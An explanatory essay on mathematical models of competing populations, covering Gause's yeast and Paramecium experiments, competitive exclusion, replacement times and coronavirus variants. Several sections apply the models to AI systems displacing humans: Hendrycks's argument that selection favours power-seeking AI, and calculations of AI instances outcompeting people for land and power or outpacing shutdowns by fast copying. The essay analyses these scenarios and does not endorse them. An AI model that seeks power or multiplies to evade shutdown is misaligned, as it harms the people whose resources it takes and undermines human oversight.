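# Mathematical Models of Competitive Replacement Between Populations, and What They Imply for AI

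## What do models of competing populations describe?

A model of competing populations is a small set of equations that describes how the sizes of two or more populations change as they draw on the same food, space or other resource. The inputs are how quickly each population grows and how strongly it limits the others. From these, the equations give each population's size at any later date, and so whether the populations settle into coexistence or one of them disappears. Mathematicians and biologists built the first such models in the 1920s and 1930s to describe fish, yeast and single-celled animals. Others have since applied the same equations to rival technologies, as *Resource competition and technological diversity* recounts, and more recently to artificial intelligence. In these models, a "population" can be anything countable whose increase depends on how many there already are.

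### Growth without limits, and with them

Take one population on its own. If every member adds, on average, the same number of new members per unit of time, then the increase is proportional to the number already present:

dN/dt = rN

A population growing exponentially has N(t) = N₀e^(rt) members at time t, where N₀ is the starting number, e is about 2.718, and r is the growth rate per member when nothing limits the population. Volterra (1928) treated r as the birth rate minus the death rate in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, so a high r can come from many births or few deaths. Setting N(t) to 2N₀ gives the doubling time, 0.693/r.

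In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Georgy Gause reported the growth rate r of *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled pond animal, in tubes holding half a cubic centimetre of oat broth. He measured r as 2.309 per day, which gives a doubling time of 0.30 days, or a little over seven hours. At that rate, one cell would have about ten million descendants after a week, but the population in the tubes levelled off at about 375.

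The usual way to describe that levelling-off is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838 and which Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed found again independently in 1920:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the population size that the available resources can sustain. Gause thought of the term in brackets as the proportion of places still vacant. Growth is nearly exponential when N is tiny, because the term is close to 1, and stops when N reaches K, because the term is then zero. His figures for the oat-broth tubes, read off the fitted curve, are as follows.

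| Day | Number of cells | Proportion of places vacant | Increase per day at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 0.945 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 137.2 | 0.633 | 200.0 |
| 3 | 319.0 | 0.149 | 109.7 |
| 4 | 369.0 | 0.016 | 13.6 |

The population adds the most cells per day when it is near half its carrying capacity. If it had kept growing exponentially from day one, it would have reached about 20,800 cells by day four.

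The carrying capacity K and the growth rate r both depend on a population's surroundings, so neither is a fixed property of a species. When Gause doubled the ration of bacteria he fed his cells, the volume of living *P. caudatum* that a tube could support rose from 64 units to 137. In *gauseR*, Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) refitted Gause's data for the same species in a salt solution and got r = 0.96 per day and K = 202.

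Volterra also simplified by treating numbers as varying smoothly and all members as alike, whatever their age or size. This does little harm for cells but matters more for people, who take many years to reach childbearing age. That is one reason to track generation time, the average time between a parent's birth and its offspring's birth. Cells that split in two and seldom die have a generation time close to their population's doubling time, but a human generation lasts between 25 and 30 years whether the population is doubling, standing still or shrinking.

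### Falling share and falling numbers

A model of two competing populations describes the number of members in each and each population's share, which is its number divided by the total of both. The shares change because of the fitness advantage, s, which is the difference between the two growth rates.

When Gause fed his cells a measured ration of bacteria, *Paramecium aurelia*, a smaller relative of *P. caudatum*, had a growth rate of 1.124 per day and *P. caudatum* one of 0.794, so *P. aurelia* had a fitness advantage of 0.33 per day. (The figure would be different per generation, so s means little without its unit of time.) If the two began with equal volumes and grew at those rates for three days without limits, *P. caudatum* would increase almost elevenfold, but its share of the total volume would fall from 50% to 27%.

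Relative decline is a fall in a population's share of the total, and it can happen even while the population grows rapidly. Absolute decline is a fall in numbers. If one population stays at 8 billion while a second starts at 8 million and doubles every year, the first initially makes up 99.9% of the total. After 17 years, the second has passed 800 billion and the first makes up less than 1%. Absolute decline can also happen without relative decline. A population of 8 billion that has no rival and shrinks by 1% a year falls to about 2.9 billion after a century but still makes up 100% of the total.

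When the total population cannot grow, a falling share means falling numbers. In a full test tube, one species can gain share only if the other loses living cells. So a falling share is alarming or harmless depending on whether something caps the total, which the share alone does not reveal. Some models work in shares from the start. *A replicator model with transport dynamics on networks for species evolution* explains that the competition equations descended from Volterra's work track population sizes, whereas "replicator" equations, common in evolutionary theory, track relative frequencies. If a type's frequency goes to zero in a replicator model, that does not show that its last member dies.

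A population's share also depends on whether one counts individuals or measures their total volume. A *P. aurelia* cell has about 0.39 times the volume of a *P. caudatum* cell. When the two species were grown separately in the salt solution, *P. aurelia* reached far higher numbers but only a slightly greater total cell volume, so counting individuals would have made it look much more successful.

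### Where the models came from

Several people arrived at these equations separately while working on different problems. Ronald Ross, who worked on malaria, wrote a pair of equations around 1910 in which the number of infected people and the number of infected mosquitoes each depended on the other. The American mathematician Alfred Lotka came across equations of the same type while studying chemical reactions, applied them to hosts and parasites in 1920, and included much of this work in a 1925 book.

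The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra took up the subject after the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona asked him whether mathematics could explain a change in the fish of the upper Adriatic. D'Ancona's market statistics from Trieste, Venice and Fiume showed that the balance had shifted towards sharks and their relatives during the First World War, when fishing declined. Volterra explained the shift with a model of predators and prey, and announced his results in 1926 in *Fluctuations in the Abundance of a Species considered Mathematically*, a short article in *Nature*. In the same body of work, he modelled two species that eat the same food and found that one ordinarily dwindles towards zero while the other approaches a fixed number.

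Volterra conceded in a footnote that Lotka had already treated the predator-prey case, but sources disagree about who first modeled competition. Textbooks such as Cinvestav Monterrey's *Competitive Lotka-Volterra Model* date Lotka's competition model to 1925. Gause, a contemporary, credited Volterra with the first treatment in 1926 and dated Lotka's analysis to 1932. Lotka noted in *The growth of mixed populations* that the biologist J.B.S. Haldane had reached a similar conclusion in 1924 about two inherited types within a species.

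Gause tested the equations by growing yeasts, and then *Paramecium*, first separately and then together, and comparing the mixed cultures with the predictions. The match was close for yeast grown with some access to air. Without air, one species held back the other more than its output of alcohol could explain, and Gause suspected other waste products. He acknowledged such discrepancies and insisted that the value of any deduction from the equations depends on whether their premises are right.

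Haldane worked mainly in a related tradition, population genetics, which he founded with the statistician Ronald Fisher and the American biologist Sewall Wright. It uses mathematics to describe how inherited variants spread within a species. Its models usually track the frequency of competing versions of a gene, and one version can take over a species whose total numbers never change. Mallet (2012) traces both population genetics and population ecology to Thomas Malthus, whose treatise on population led Darwin and Wallace independently to natural selection, and criticises evolutionary genetics for having since tended to ignore population ecology. The split still causes confusion, because geneticists use "replacement" primarily to mean a change in shares, while ecologists use it to mean a change in numbers.

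### The request for a model of AI

In 2023 the evolutionary case for AI displacing people was mostly verbal. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between militaries would favour AI systems that take over human roles and gain power. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that April in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that he "would find an actual model very useful" in this case. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and he could not see why someone who put the probability of doom above 80% had not built one.

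Cowen wanted the model to include two things. First, people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so selection should favour pleasing systems, for a while at least. Second, people can make contracts with AI systems, as an employer does with an employee, under which a system that does no work attracts no further investment. Neither idea refutes Hendrycks. Cowen allowed that both might hold only in the early period, and what pleases a buyer may not be good for everyone else. But a verbal argument can leave such factors out, while anyone writing equations has to specify what makes one AI system multiply faster than another.

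Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model humans and AI as two interacting populations. People can restore AI systems after a breakdown and can favour those that have helped them, which is close to Cowen's first suggestion. In their model, selection can favour helpful AI as long as AI depends on people for its recovery and people direct their help accurately. Even then, selection may not favour enough helpfulness for humans to survive. They cite other formal work from the same year, by Harris on AI systems that design their successors and by Chakraborty on humans and AI as mutually beneficial populations.

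The simplest competition models are better at explaining a mechanism than at forecasting a particular case, and putting an argument into equations does not make its premises true. The models do help separate three questions that the phrase "AI replaces humans" combines: which population wins, how fast, and whether the other disappears or only shrinks as a share of the total. Gause's experiments with *Paramecium* in tubes illustrate the differences between these questions.

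In the experiments described above, *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum* every time. Gause and two colleagues later found that this was partly because the bacterium he had used as food produced waste that held *P. caudatum* back. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* better tolerated the waste that accumulates in a culture. The winner then depended on whether quick feeding or tolerance of waste mattered more.

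By about the fifth day the two species together were using all the food, and from then on one could gain only as individuals were lost. Most losses came from Gause removing a tenth of each culture daily to count it, so this sampling largely set the speed of replacement. After each removal both species grew back, and *P. aurelia* recovered a little more than it had lost. A smaller daily sample would presumably have slowed the replacement without changing the winner. Gause thought that his equations could identify the species that would be displaced, but he left the rate of displacement to further research.

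*P. caudatum* disappeared because both species lived on the same fixed daily ration of bacteria, so growth in one left less food for the other. In the earlier example, the constant population of 8 billion fell below 1% of the total but came to no harm, because the newcomers did not use up what it lived on. The outcome for humans therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems use land, electricity and materials that people need to stay alive.

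## When does one competitor drive the other to extinction?

The logistic equation describes a population that only has its own members to contend with. Adding a rival takes one more term. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations apply it to two populations at once:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates, and K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities each would reach alone. The bracket is still the proportion of places left vacant, but now both populations fill places. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one member of population 2 holds back population 1's growth, compared with one member of population 1. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two members of population 2 take up as much of population 1's room as one of its own members does. The coefficient α₂₁ measures the effect of population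 1 on population 2 in the same way, and it need not equal α₁₂.

According to Gause, the coefficient is zero if the two species live on different things, close to 1 if they use the same things in much the same way, and well above 1 if the rival eats heavily or fouls the surroundings. When he grew two yeasts together without air, one unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* held back *Saccharomyces* 3.15 times as much as a unit of *Saccharomyces* did, partly because it made more than twice as much alcohol. The coefficient for the effect of *Saccharomyces* on *Schizosaccharomyces* was only 0.439.

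### The invasion test

Population 1 can invade if a few of its members, added when population 2 is at its carrying capacity, increase in number. N₁ is then small enough to ignore, so the bracket in population 1's growth equation becomes 1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁. Population 1 grows if this is positive, which requires K₁ to be greater than α₁₂K₂. That is, population 2 at its carrying capacity must leave some of population 1's carrying capacity unused. By the same reasoning, population 2 can invade if K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. Each population either can or cannot invade the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

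| Can population 1 invade? | Can population 2 invade? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Population 1 excludes population 2 |
| No | Yes | Population 2 excludes population 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| No | No | Starting numbers decide which one survives |

When both can invade, neither disappears, because each recovers whenever it becomes rare. When neither can, whichever is established keeps the other out.

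Take K₁ = 1000, K₂ = 800, α₁₂ = 0.5 and α₂₁ = 0.6. Population 2 at its fullest takes up 0.5 × 800 = 400 of population 1's 1000 places, so population 1 can invade. Population 1 at its fullest takes up 0.6 × 1000 = 600 of population 2's 800 places, so population 2 can invade too. They settle where both brackets equal zero:

N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = 600/0.7 ≈ 857

N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = 200/0.7 ≈ 286

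The two populations coexist here, but population 2's absolute size falls steeply, to little more than a third of the 800 members it would have had alone.

If α₂₁ rises to 0.9, population 1 at its fullest takes up 900 places, more than the 800 that population 2 has, so population 2 dies out and population 1 goes to 1000. The level at which population 2 settles falls gradually as α₂₁ rises. It would be about 154 with α₂₁ at 0.7, about 17 at 0.79, and zero at 0.8.

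Both populations can persist only if α₁₂ × α₂₁ is less than 1, which follows from multiplying the two invasion conditions. Roughly, each population must limit itself more than it limits its rival, usually because their needs only partly overlap.

### What the growth rates do

Neither invasion condition contains r₁ or r₂. The growth rate multiplies the whole bracket, so it changes how fast a rare population grows or shrinks, but not which of the two it does. A formal stability analysis from Cinvestav Monterrey gives the same result. If r₁ in the example above were a thousand times larger, the two populations would still settle at 857 and 286. A high growth rate can even hurt a population, because it also multiplies the penalty for crowding. With α₂₁ at 0.9, a rare population 2 shrinks at a rate of 0.125 × r₂, so doubling r₂ makes it vanish twice as fast.

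When the outcome depends on starting numbers, growth rates also affect which population wins. Suppose both carrying capacities are 1000 and both competition coefficients are 1.5, so that neither population can invade the other. If the growth rates are equal, the population that starts with more members wins, so population 2 wins if it starts at 20 and population 1 starts at 10. But if population 1 grows twice as fast, it catches up when each has about 40 members, long before crowding matters, and goes on to exclude population 2. If population 2 is already at 1000 when population 1 arrives, population 1 loses no matter how high its growth rate is.

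Gause's yeast experiments show that a species' growth rate can be a poor guide to whether it persists against a competitor. Without air, *Saccharomyces* grew at about 0.22 per hour and *Schizosaccharomyces* at 0.06 or less. Applying the invasion test to his published figures gives these results:

| Conditions | K of *Saccharomyces* | Places its rival would fill | Can it invade? | K of *Schizosaccharomyces* | Places its rival would fill | Can it invade? |
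|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No air, 1931 | 13.0 | 18.3 | No | 5.8 | 5.7 | Barely |
| No air, 1932 | 6.25 | 9.2 | No | 3.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Some air, 1932 | 9.8 | 8.6 | Yes | 6.9 | 8.3 | No |

Without air, the yeast that grew several times faster loses. The 1931 margin is too small to trust, however, because Gause's separate estimates of the coefficient behind the 5.7 ran from 0.35 to 0.50, and at 0.50 neither yeast could invade. A little air reverses the outcome for the same two species.

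With the 1931 figures, the equations predict that *Saccharomyces* eventually loses in the airless tubes, despite an early lead. If both yeasts start at 0.45 units, it has about seven times the volume of its rival after 40 hours, and only then begins a slow decline. Gause never saw this decline, and his set-up could not have produced it. Alcohol built up until growth stopped, and he did not renew the liquid, so neither yeast could displace the other. A short experiment measures only which population grows faster into empty space.

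The claim that growth rates do not matter holds only if something other than the growth rate, r, fixes the number of places, K. Whether that is so depends on what r stands for. Volterra's equations have no separate K. Each population has a growth rate and coefficients for how strongly members of either population reduce it, and the carrying capacity is the growth rate divided by the population's effect on itself, so raising r also raises K. *An Extension of Two Species Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* (Ba, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2021) states the four outcomes in this form, dividing each competitive effect by the growth rate of the population that suffers it. In this form, a faster-growing population is harder to exclude.

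It is often fair to assume that the number of AI instances the world can sustain does not depend on how fast they are copied. A data centre with a fixed number of chips can run the same number of instances whether making a copy takes a second or a day, so fast copying alone does not determine who wins. If AI instances are population 1 and people are population 2, people persist as long as K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. Suppose the world could sustain 10 billion people alone or a trillion AI instances alone. People would then persist if each instance took up less than a hundredth of the room that one person needs. Faster copying would bring about the outcome sooner but would not change that threshold, whereas more chips and power stations would lower it by raising K₁.

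Fast copying also would not help AI win if neither population can invade the other. In that case, the established population has the advantage under the equations, and there are already about 8 billion people.

### Gause's *Paramecium* tubes

Gause's yeast experiments let him watch two species grow until they filled a tube. He designed the *Paramecium* experiments to find out what happens afterwards, when food keeps arriving but the two species together already eat all of it.

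He put 20 cells of each species into five cubic centimetres of salt solution at 26°C, with a measured dose of one kind of bacterium that could not multiply in the solution. Each day he took out a tenth of the culture to count, spun the rest in a centrifuge so that the cells sank, and replaced the old liquid with fresh solution and bacteria. He kept 21 tubes going for 25 days, twelve with a single species and nine with pairs drawn from *P. aurelia*, *P. caudatum* and a third single-celled animal, *Stylonychia pustulata*. One species displaced the other in every pairing, and *Stylonychia* lost to both kinds of *Paramecium*.

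Gause repeated the experiment with less food and a better-controlled solution, and got cleaner numbers. Grown alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. Because both lived on the same ration, Gause reasoned that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 105/64 = 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, and he used 1.64 and its inverse, 0.61, as the competition coefficients. On the fifth day, a tube containing both species held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. That is equivalent to 65 + 25 × 1.64 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly the 105 that the food could support.

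On these figures, the invasion test gives neither species an advantage. *P. caudatum* at its carrying capacity would fill 1.64 × 64 = 105 of *P. aurelia*'s 105 places, and *P. aurelia* at its own would fill all 64 of *P. caudatum*'s. This tie was inevitable because Gause derived the coefficients from the carrying capacities. These numbers alone imply that any mixture of the two species that used up the food could have lasted indefinitely.

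The daily sampling, which largely set the speed of the replacement, also broke the tie. If we treat it as a steady loss of 0.105 per day, each species levels off where growth balances the loss, at K(1 − 0.105/r), which is 95.2 units for *P. aurelia* and 55.5 for *P. caudatum*. *P. aurelia* can invade because its level is above the 1.64 × 55.5 = 91 units it needs. *P. caudatum* cannot, because it needs more than 58 units, so *P. aurelia*, the faster grower, wins. If people shut down AI instances at a steady rate, fast copying would help those instances in the same way.

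Gause's experiments fit the theory less closely than textbook accounts suggest. In the first days, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because *P. aurelia* ate some of an overly dense supply of bacteria. To match his curves, Gause had to assume that *P. aurelia* helped *P. caudatum* at first, then switch to the food-based coefficients later. The equations assume constant coefficients, so his results are good evidence that exclusion happens but weaker evidence for the exact equations.

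Garvey and Fowler (2024), in *The Principle of Competitive Survival*, doubt that competition for food should lead to exclusion at all. They argue that the classical equations describe populations attacking each other, whereas competitors for food "might starve, but they do not fight". In their own model, every population eats from shared resources, and its carrying capacity depends on how much is left. They prove that any number of populations will always coexist under these conditions. But their assumptions more or less guarantee this result, because scarcity lowers a population's carrying capacity without lowering its growth rate when it is rare, so a few newcomers can always increase as long as any food remains. Real animals need a minimum food supply to replace their dead, and a competitor can reduce the supply below that minimum. *P. caudatum* disappeared from tubes it shared with *P.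 aurelia*, and nobody has suggested that *P. aurelia* attacked it, although waste from the bacteria they ate did play a part.

Gause found that *P. aurelia* and *Paramecium bursaria* could coexist on a mixed diet of bacteria and yeast. In *The Principles of Biocoenology*, he attributed this to their feeding habits. Both could live anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria floating in the upper liquid, and *P. bursaria* of the yeast that sank to the bottom. If he disturbed the proportions, competition pushed each species back to where it fed best and the mixture recovered. However, *P. aurelia* was sensitive to the waste of *P. bursaria*, and the old balance did not return where *P. bursaria* was already abundant. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure, shows that *P. caudatum* also survived alongside *P. bursaria* but died out alongside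 *P. aurelia*.

Feeding in different places may not be the whole explanation. Green algae living inside *P. bursaria* supply it with sugars. In *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, researchers grew *P. bursaria* with and without its algae, against either of two other single-celled animals that eat the same bacteria. The competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but otherwise one excluded the other. The private food supply allowed them to coexist, though chemicals that *P. bursaria* released also seem to have affected one of the rivals.

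### Hardin's principle, and whether anything could refute it

By the 1940s British ecologists were calling the general lesson "Gause's principle", although Gause had credited the theory to others. The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave it its lasting name in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960), where he stated it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He acknowledged that all four words were ambiguous and chose them for that reason, because nobody yet knew the principle's exact limits.

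Hardin's weak form of the competitive exclusion principle applies to two populations that do not interbreed. If they live in the same way and in the same place, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. The strong form assumes that one always multiplies faster, on the grounds that no two real processes ever run at precisely equal rates.

His illustration was a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each in proportion to what they hold. Eventually the second depositor has everything. The growth rate decides the outcome here without contradicting the invasion conditions, because the bank works like Gause's tubes. The two depositors share one limit and a recurring loss falls on both in proportion, so they differ only in how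 fast they grow back. If any of those features is missing, an advantage of 0.01 percentage points no longer guarantees that the second depositor takes over.

The competitive exclusion principle becomes hard to test when two similar species live together. David Lack, who studied the Galápagos finches, at first thought that the differences in their beaks had little to do with food. He changed his mind after reading Gause. Three species of ground finch shared the same habitat on the same islands, so he reasoned that something must be keeping them from competing fully. Simha (2022) says the principle obliges ecologists to find a difference behind every case of coexistence. Since any two species differ in some way, an ecologist who keeps looking will always find one. If exclusion confirms the principle and coexistence only shows that the two species were not complete competitors, no observation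 can count against it.

Critics said so at the time. Hardin quoted three ecologists who had warned in 1952 of "a circular process". The ecologist L. C. Cole saw little justification for the principle as usually stated, and no need to believe it, in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), which appeared in the same journal just over three months after Hardin's article. He worried that a "trite maxim" could lead researchers to neglect important evidence.

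Hardin accepted the circularity and denied that it was a fault. He thought the exclusion principle should have the same standing in ecology as Newton's first law has in physics. Under that law, a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Gravity acts on everything, so nobody has ever seen a body the law describes, and any curved path shows that a force was present. Physicists test the law only as part of a system of laws, and when a prediction fails they decide which part to change.

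The comparison with Newton's system is logically fair, but it overstates how developed ecological theory is. Newton's system includes a law of gravity that fixes the size of the force in advance, so a planet in the wrong place is evidence against the system. Hardin conceded that nobody yet knew what the corresponding ecological system was. The exclusion principle becomes testable when someone measures the relevant difference between species before seeing the result, or removes that difference and observes what happens. Gause took a version of the first approach with his yeasts. In the tubes with some air, competition coefficients calculated from each species' alcohol production nearly matched those calculated from its growth in the mixture. Removing the algae from *P. bursaria* is a better test, because coexistence could have continued without them but did not.

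The competitive exclusion principle does not by itself imply that people and AI systems cannot coexist. It applies only to complete competitors, and whether people and AI systems are complete competitors is most of what is in dispute.

Even when one species is certain to die out, it may be impossible to predict which one. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his colleagues kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers under various conditions. One species died out in every experiment, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one, however carefully Park controlled them. The equations would allow this if neither species could invade an established population of the other and their starting numbers were close to the line that separates one outcome from the other, where small chance events could decide the result. Hardin thought it far from clear how to interpret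 the experiments, and took them as a sign of how little anyone knew about competition.

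## How long does replacement take for a given advantage?

The invasion test shows which population wins, but not how long replacement takes. That time depends mainly on the fitness advantage s, the difference between the two growth rates.

### The logistic law for shares

Let populations 1 and 2 grow at rates r₁ and r₂, and divide the first by the second:

N₁/N₂ = (starting ratio) × e^((r₁ − r₂)t) = (starting ratio) × e^(st)

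If p is population 1's share of the total, N₁/N₂ equals p/(1 − p), which are the odds that a member picked at random belongs to population 1. Taking logarithms of both sides, with p₀ as the starting share, gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + st

The log of the odds therefore rises by s per unit of time. The newcomer's share, p, follows an S-shaped curve described by dp/dt = sp(1 − p), which is the logistic equation with a share in place of population size. Growing from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 99% (odds of 99 to 1) multiplies the odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so the change takes 9.19/s. The newcomer reaches 10% after about a quarter of that time and 50% after half of it.

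In an empty tube, *Paramecium aurelia* has a growth-rate advantage of 0.33 per day over *P. caudatum*. At that advantage, its share of the population would rise from 1% to 99% in four weeks. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, crowding reduces both growth rates, and if it reduces them by the same proportion, the difference between them shrinks by that proportion too. With nine-tenths of the places taken, the advantage falls to 0.033 per day and replacement takes ten times as long.

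Replacement is very slow when the advantage is small. In Hardin's example of a bank where one depositor earns 2% interest and the other 2.01%, the second depositor would need about 47,000 years to go from half of the money to 99% of it.

For people, with 25 years to a generation, the law gives these times:

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,190 | 230,000 |
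| 1% | 919 | 23,000 |
| 5% | 184 | 4,600 |
| 10% | 92 | 2,300 |

For replacement to take 300 years, or 12 generations, s would have to be about 77% per generation. The average member of the growing population would then leave more than twice as many descendants as the average rival each generation. Even replacement over a thousand years requires 23%. War or a new disease can temporarily produce gaps that large by raising one population's death rate. Migration and intermarriage can shift shares without any difference in growth. So an advantage of 1% cannot explain how one human population replaces another within centuries. This matters for claims that a small demographic advantage eliminated the Neanderthals.

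Populations that double quickly replace their rivals sooner. If the rival population stays constant, s is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, and going from 1% to 99% of the combined population always takes 13.3 doublings. The last column below is for a population that starts as a single copy against a rival population of 8 billion.

| Doubling time | From 1% to 99% | From one copy to 99% |
|---|---|---|
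| One year | 13.3 years | 40 years |
| One month | 13.3 months | 3.3 years |
| Five days | 66 days | 198 days |

The number of running AI instances could in principle double this fast, though defining their growth rate is not straightforward. The table assumes that the rival population stays constant, like the 8 billion in the earlier example. If chips or electricity run out before the newcomer reaches 792 billion, the two populations' shares stop changing.

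### Starting from one copy

The single copy starts out eighty million times smaller than a population that already has a 1% share, yet it takes only three times as long to reach 99%. Each doubling takes the same time whether it adds one member or a billion, so the time saved by a head start grows only with the logarithm of its size.

Geneticists usually apply this to a population of fixed size N in which one member acquires a beneficial mutation. A *selective sweep* is the mutation's rise from that one copy to the whole population. The odds have to go from about 1/N to about N, so the sweep takes roughly (2/s) ln N. *A coalescent model for the effect of advantageous mutations* gives the time as (2/s) ln(2N), because N people carry 2N copies of each gene. With s at 1% per generation, a sweep takes about 1,840 generations among 10,000 members and about 4,560 among 8 billion, so it takes only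 about two and a half times as long in a population 800,000 times larger.

The formula somewhat overestimates the time when s is small. Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves*, prove that 2 ln(sN)/s is a better approximation in large populations. Most new mutations die out early, and the survivors tend to be those that happened to spread quickly at first. Among survivors, the average number of copies after time t is e^(st)/s, as though the mutation had begun with 1/s copies instead of one. The end of the sweep is also faster, because once the old type is down to about 1/s members, it quickly dies out by chance. With an advantage of 1%, the correction shortens the sweep to about 3,640 generations in a population of 8 billion and halves it in a population of 10,000.

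### Most new copies disappear

The lucky start matters because an advantage does not protect a single copy. Suppose each copy leaves a random number of offspring, averaging 1 + s, with the spread of a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent rare events). Its line dies out if every offspring's line dies out. If π is the chance that the line survives forever, then

1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π)

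For small s, expanding the right-hand side gives sπ ≈ π²/2, so π ≈ 2s, a result J.B.S. Haldane derived. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 98% chance of vanishing. Much of this loss happens in the first generation, when the chance of disappearing is about 37% for small s, according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*.

The factor of 2 depends on how unevenly members reproduce. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general chance that a beneficial mutation survives as 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, so a population in which a few members produce most of the offspring loses more of its beneficial mutations. In the model that Boenkost and colleagues use, members die and reproduce one at a time. The variance is about twice as large as in the case that gives 2s, so the chance of survival is close to s.

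Haldane's approximation also fails for large advantages, since 2s reaches 100% at s = 0.5, where the exact equation gives 58%. For a type that doubles every generation, the exact equation gives 80%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested the approximation with 200,000 simulations for each value of s, each starting with one copy in a population of 250,000. The results followed 2s for small s and fell below it for larger s.

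Dying out by chance is mainly a risk for newcomers that start alone. If a hundred copies have a 1% advantage, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaving a surviving line, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A company that launches ten thousand AI instances at once therefore has almost no risk of losing them all to bad luck. A fault that all ten thousand share could still eliminate them, because their chances of survival would not be independent.

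### Testing the law on coronavirus variants

Variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, suit the law well because each infection passes on the variant it came from, and laboratories recorded the shares as they changed. A "member" here is a current infection. The data also show early chance losses. In *Global estimates of the fitness advantage of SARS-CoV-2 variant Omicron*, van Dorp, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) reported that in many countries a few cases appeared, then none for many days, before the variant took off. They excluded this stage by fitting each country's data only from the point when the new variant had reached 10%.

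*Twin peaks* (Elliott, Eales and colleagues, 2022) used swabs from randomly chosen residents to estimate how fast the log odds rose in England. The last column applies the law to these rates.

| Newcomer | Rival | Advantage per day | 1% to 99% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Earlier strains | 0.029 | 317 days |
| Delta | Alpha | 0.085 | 108 days |
| Omicron | Delta | 0.207 | 44 days |
| BA.2 (a later form of Omicron) | Other Omicron | 0.104 | 88 days |

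The observed dates match these predictions only in part, and the closest match is for Omicron. With an advantage of 0.207 per day, Omicron should take 10.6 days to go from half of infections to 90%. *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England* (Eales, de Oliveira Martins and colleagues, 2022) reports that it took nine days, from 14 to 23 December 2021. This is a weak test because the dates and the rate come from the same survey.

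Delta's share of UK infections rose faster than its fitted rate predicts. *COVID-19 due to the B.1.617.2 (Delta) variant compared to B.1.1.7 (Alpha) variant* reports that the share went from 0.09% at the beginning of April 2021 to over 98% at the end of June. That took about 90 days, but the law with s = 0.085 predicts 128. Infected travellers may account for some of the gap, since each arrival carrying a rare variant raises its share without any transmission inside the country.

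The mismatch is worst for Alpha. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) reports that Alpha rose from nothing to almost 100% of English cases in 25 weeks, compared with 317 days, or 45 weeks. It estimates that a person with Alpha infected 54% more people than a person with an earlier strain, with an average of 6.5 days from one infection to the next. By the paper's equations, if the earlier strains hold steady, Alpha's advantage is about 0.07 per day, enough to go from 1% to 99% of cases in 18 weeks. Elliott and colleagues' lower figure is an average from November to April, which leaves out Alpha's rapid rise in October.

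An average value of s leaves out much of the variation, because s depends on how much people mix. A variant that infects 54% more people per case has a larger absolute advantage when each case infects many people. Blanquart and colleagues found that Alpha's advantage shrank as transmission fell, and its rise slowed visibly at a share of about 70%. A variant that passes from person to person sooner can lose its advantage when the epidemic starts to shrink.

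Omicron's advantage was no steadier. Eales and colleagues estimated it at 0.37 per day on 3 December and 0.11 on 8 January. Omicron's share of cases would rise from 1% to 99% in 25 days at the first rate and in 84 days at the second. Eales and colleagues suggest that Omicron's shorter generation time or its early spread among young and sociable people could explain the decline. Paton, Overton and Ward (2022), in *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron*, instead found that the rate of replacement fell by about half between 14 and 15 December. It fell everywhere at the same time, although Omicron had 78% of cases in London and 23% in the North East. The competition itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop, and Paton and colleagues think people may have changed their behaviour after public health warnings.

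Their case counts also show whether each variant was growing or shrinking, which the law leaves out. On 5 December Omicron cases were doubling every 1.56 days while Delta cases were roughly level, so nearly all of Omicron's advantage came from its own growth. By Christmas Eve Omicron cases were doubling only every two weeks and Delta cases were halving every six days, so most of the advantage came from Delta's decline. The log odds rise in the same way in both situations, so the shares alone do not show whether Delta cases were holding steady or falling fast.

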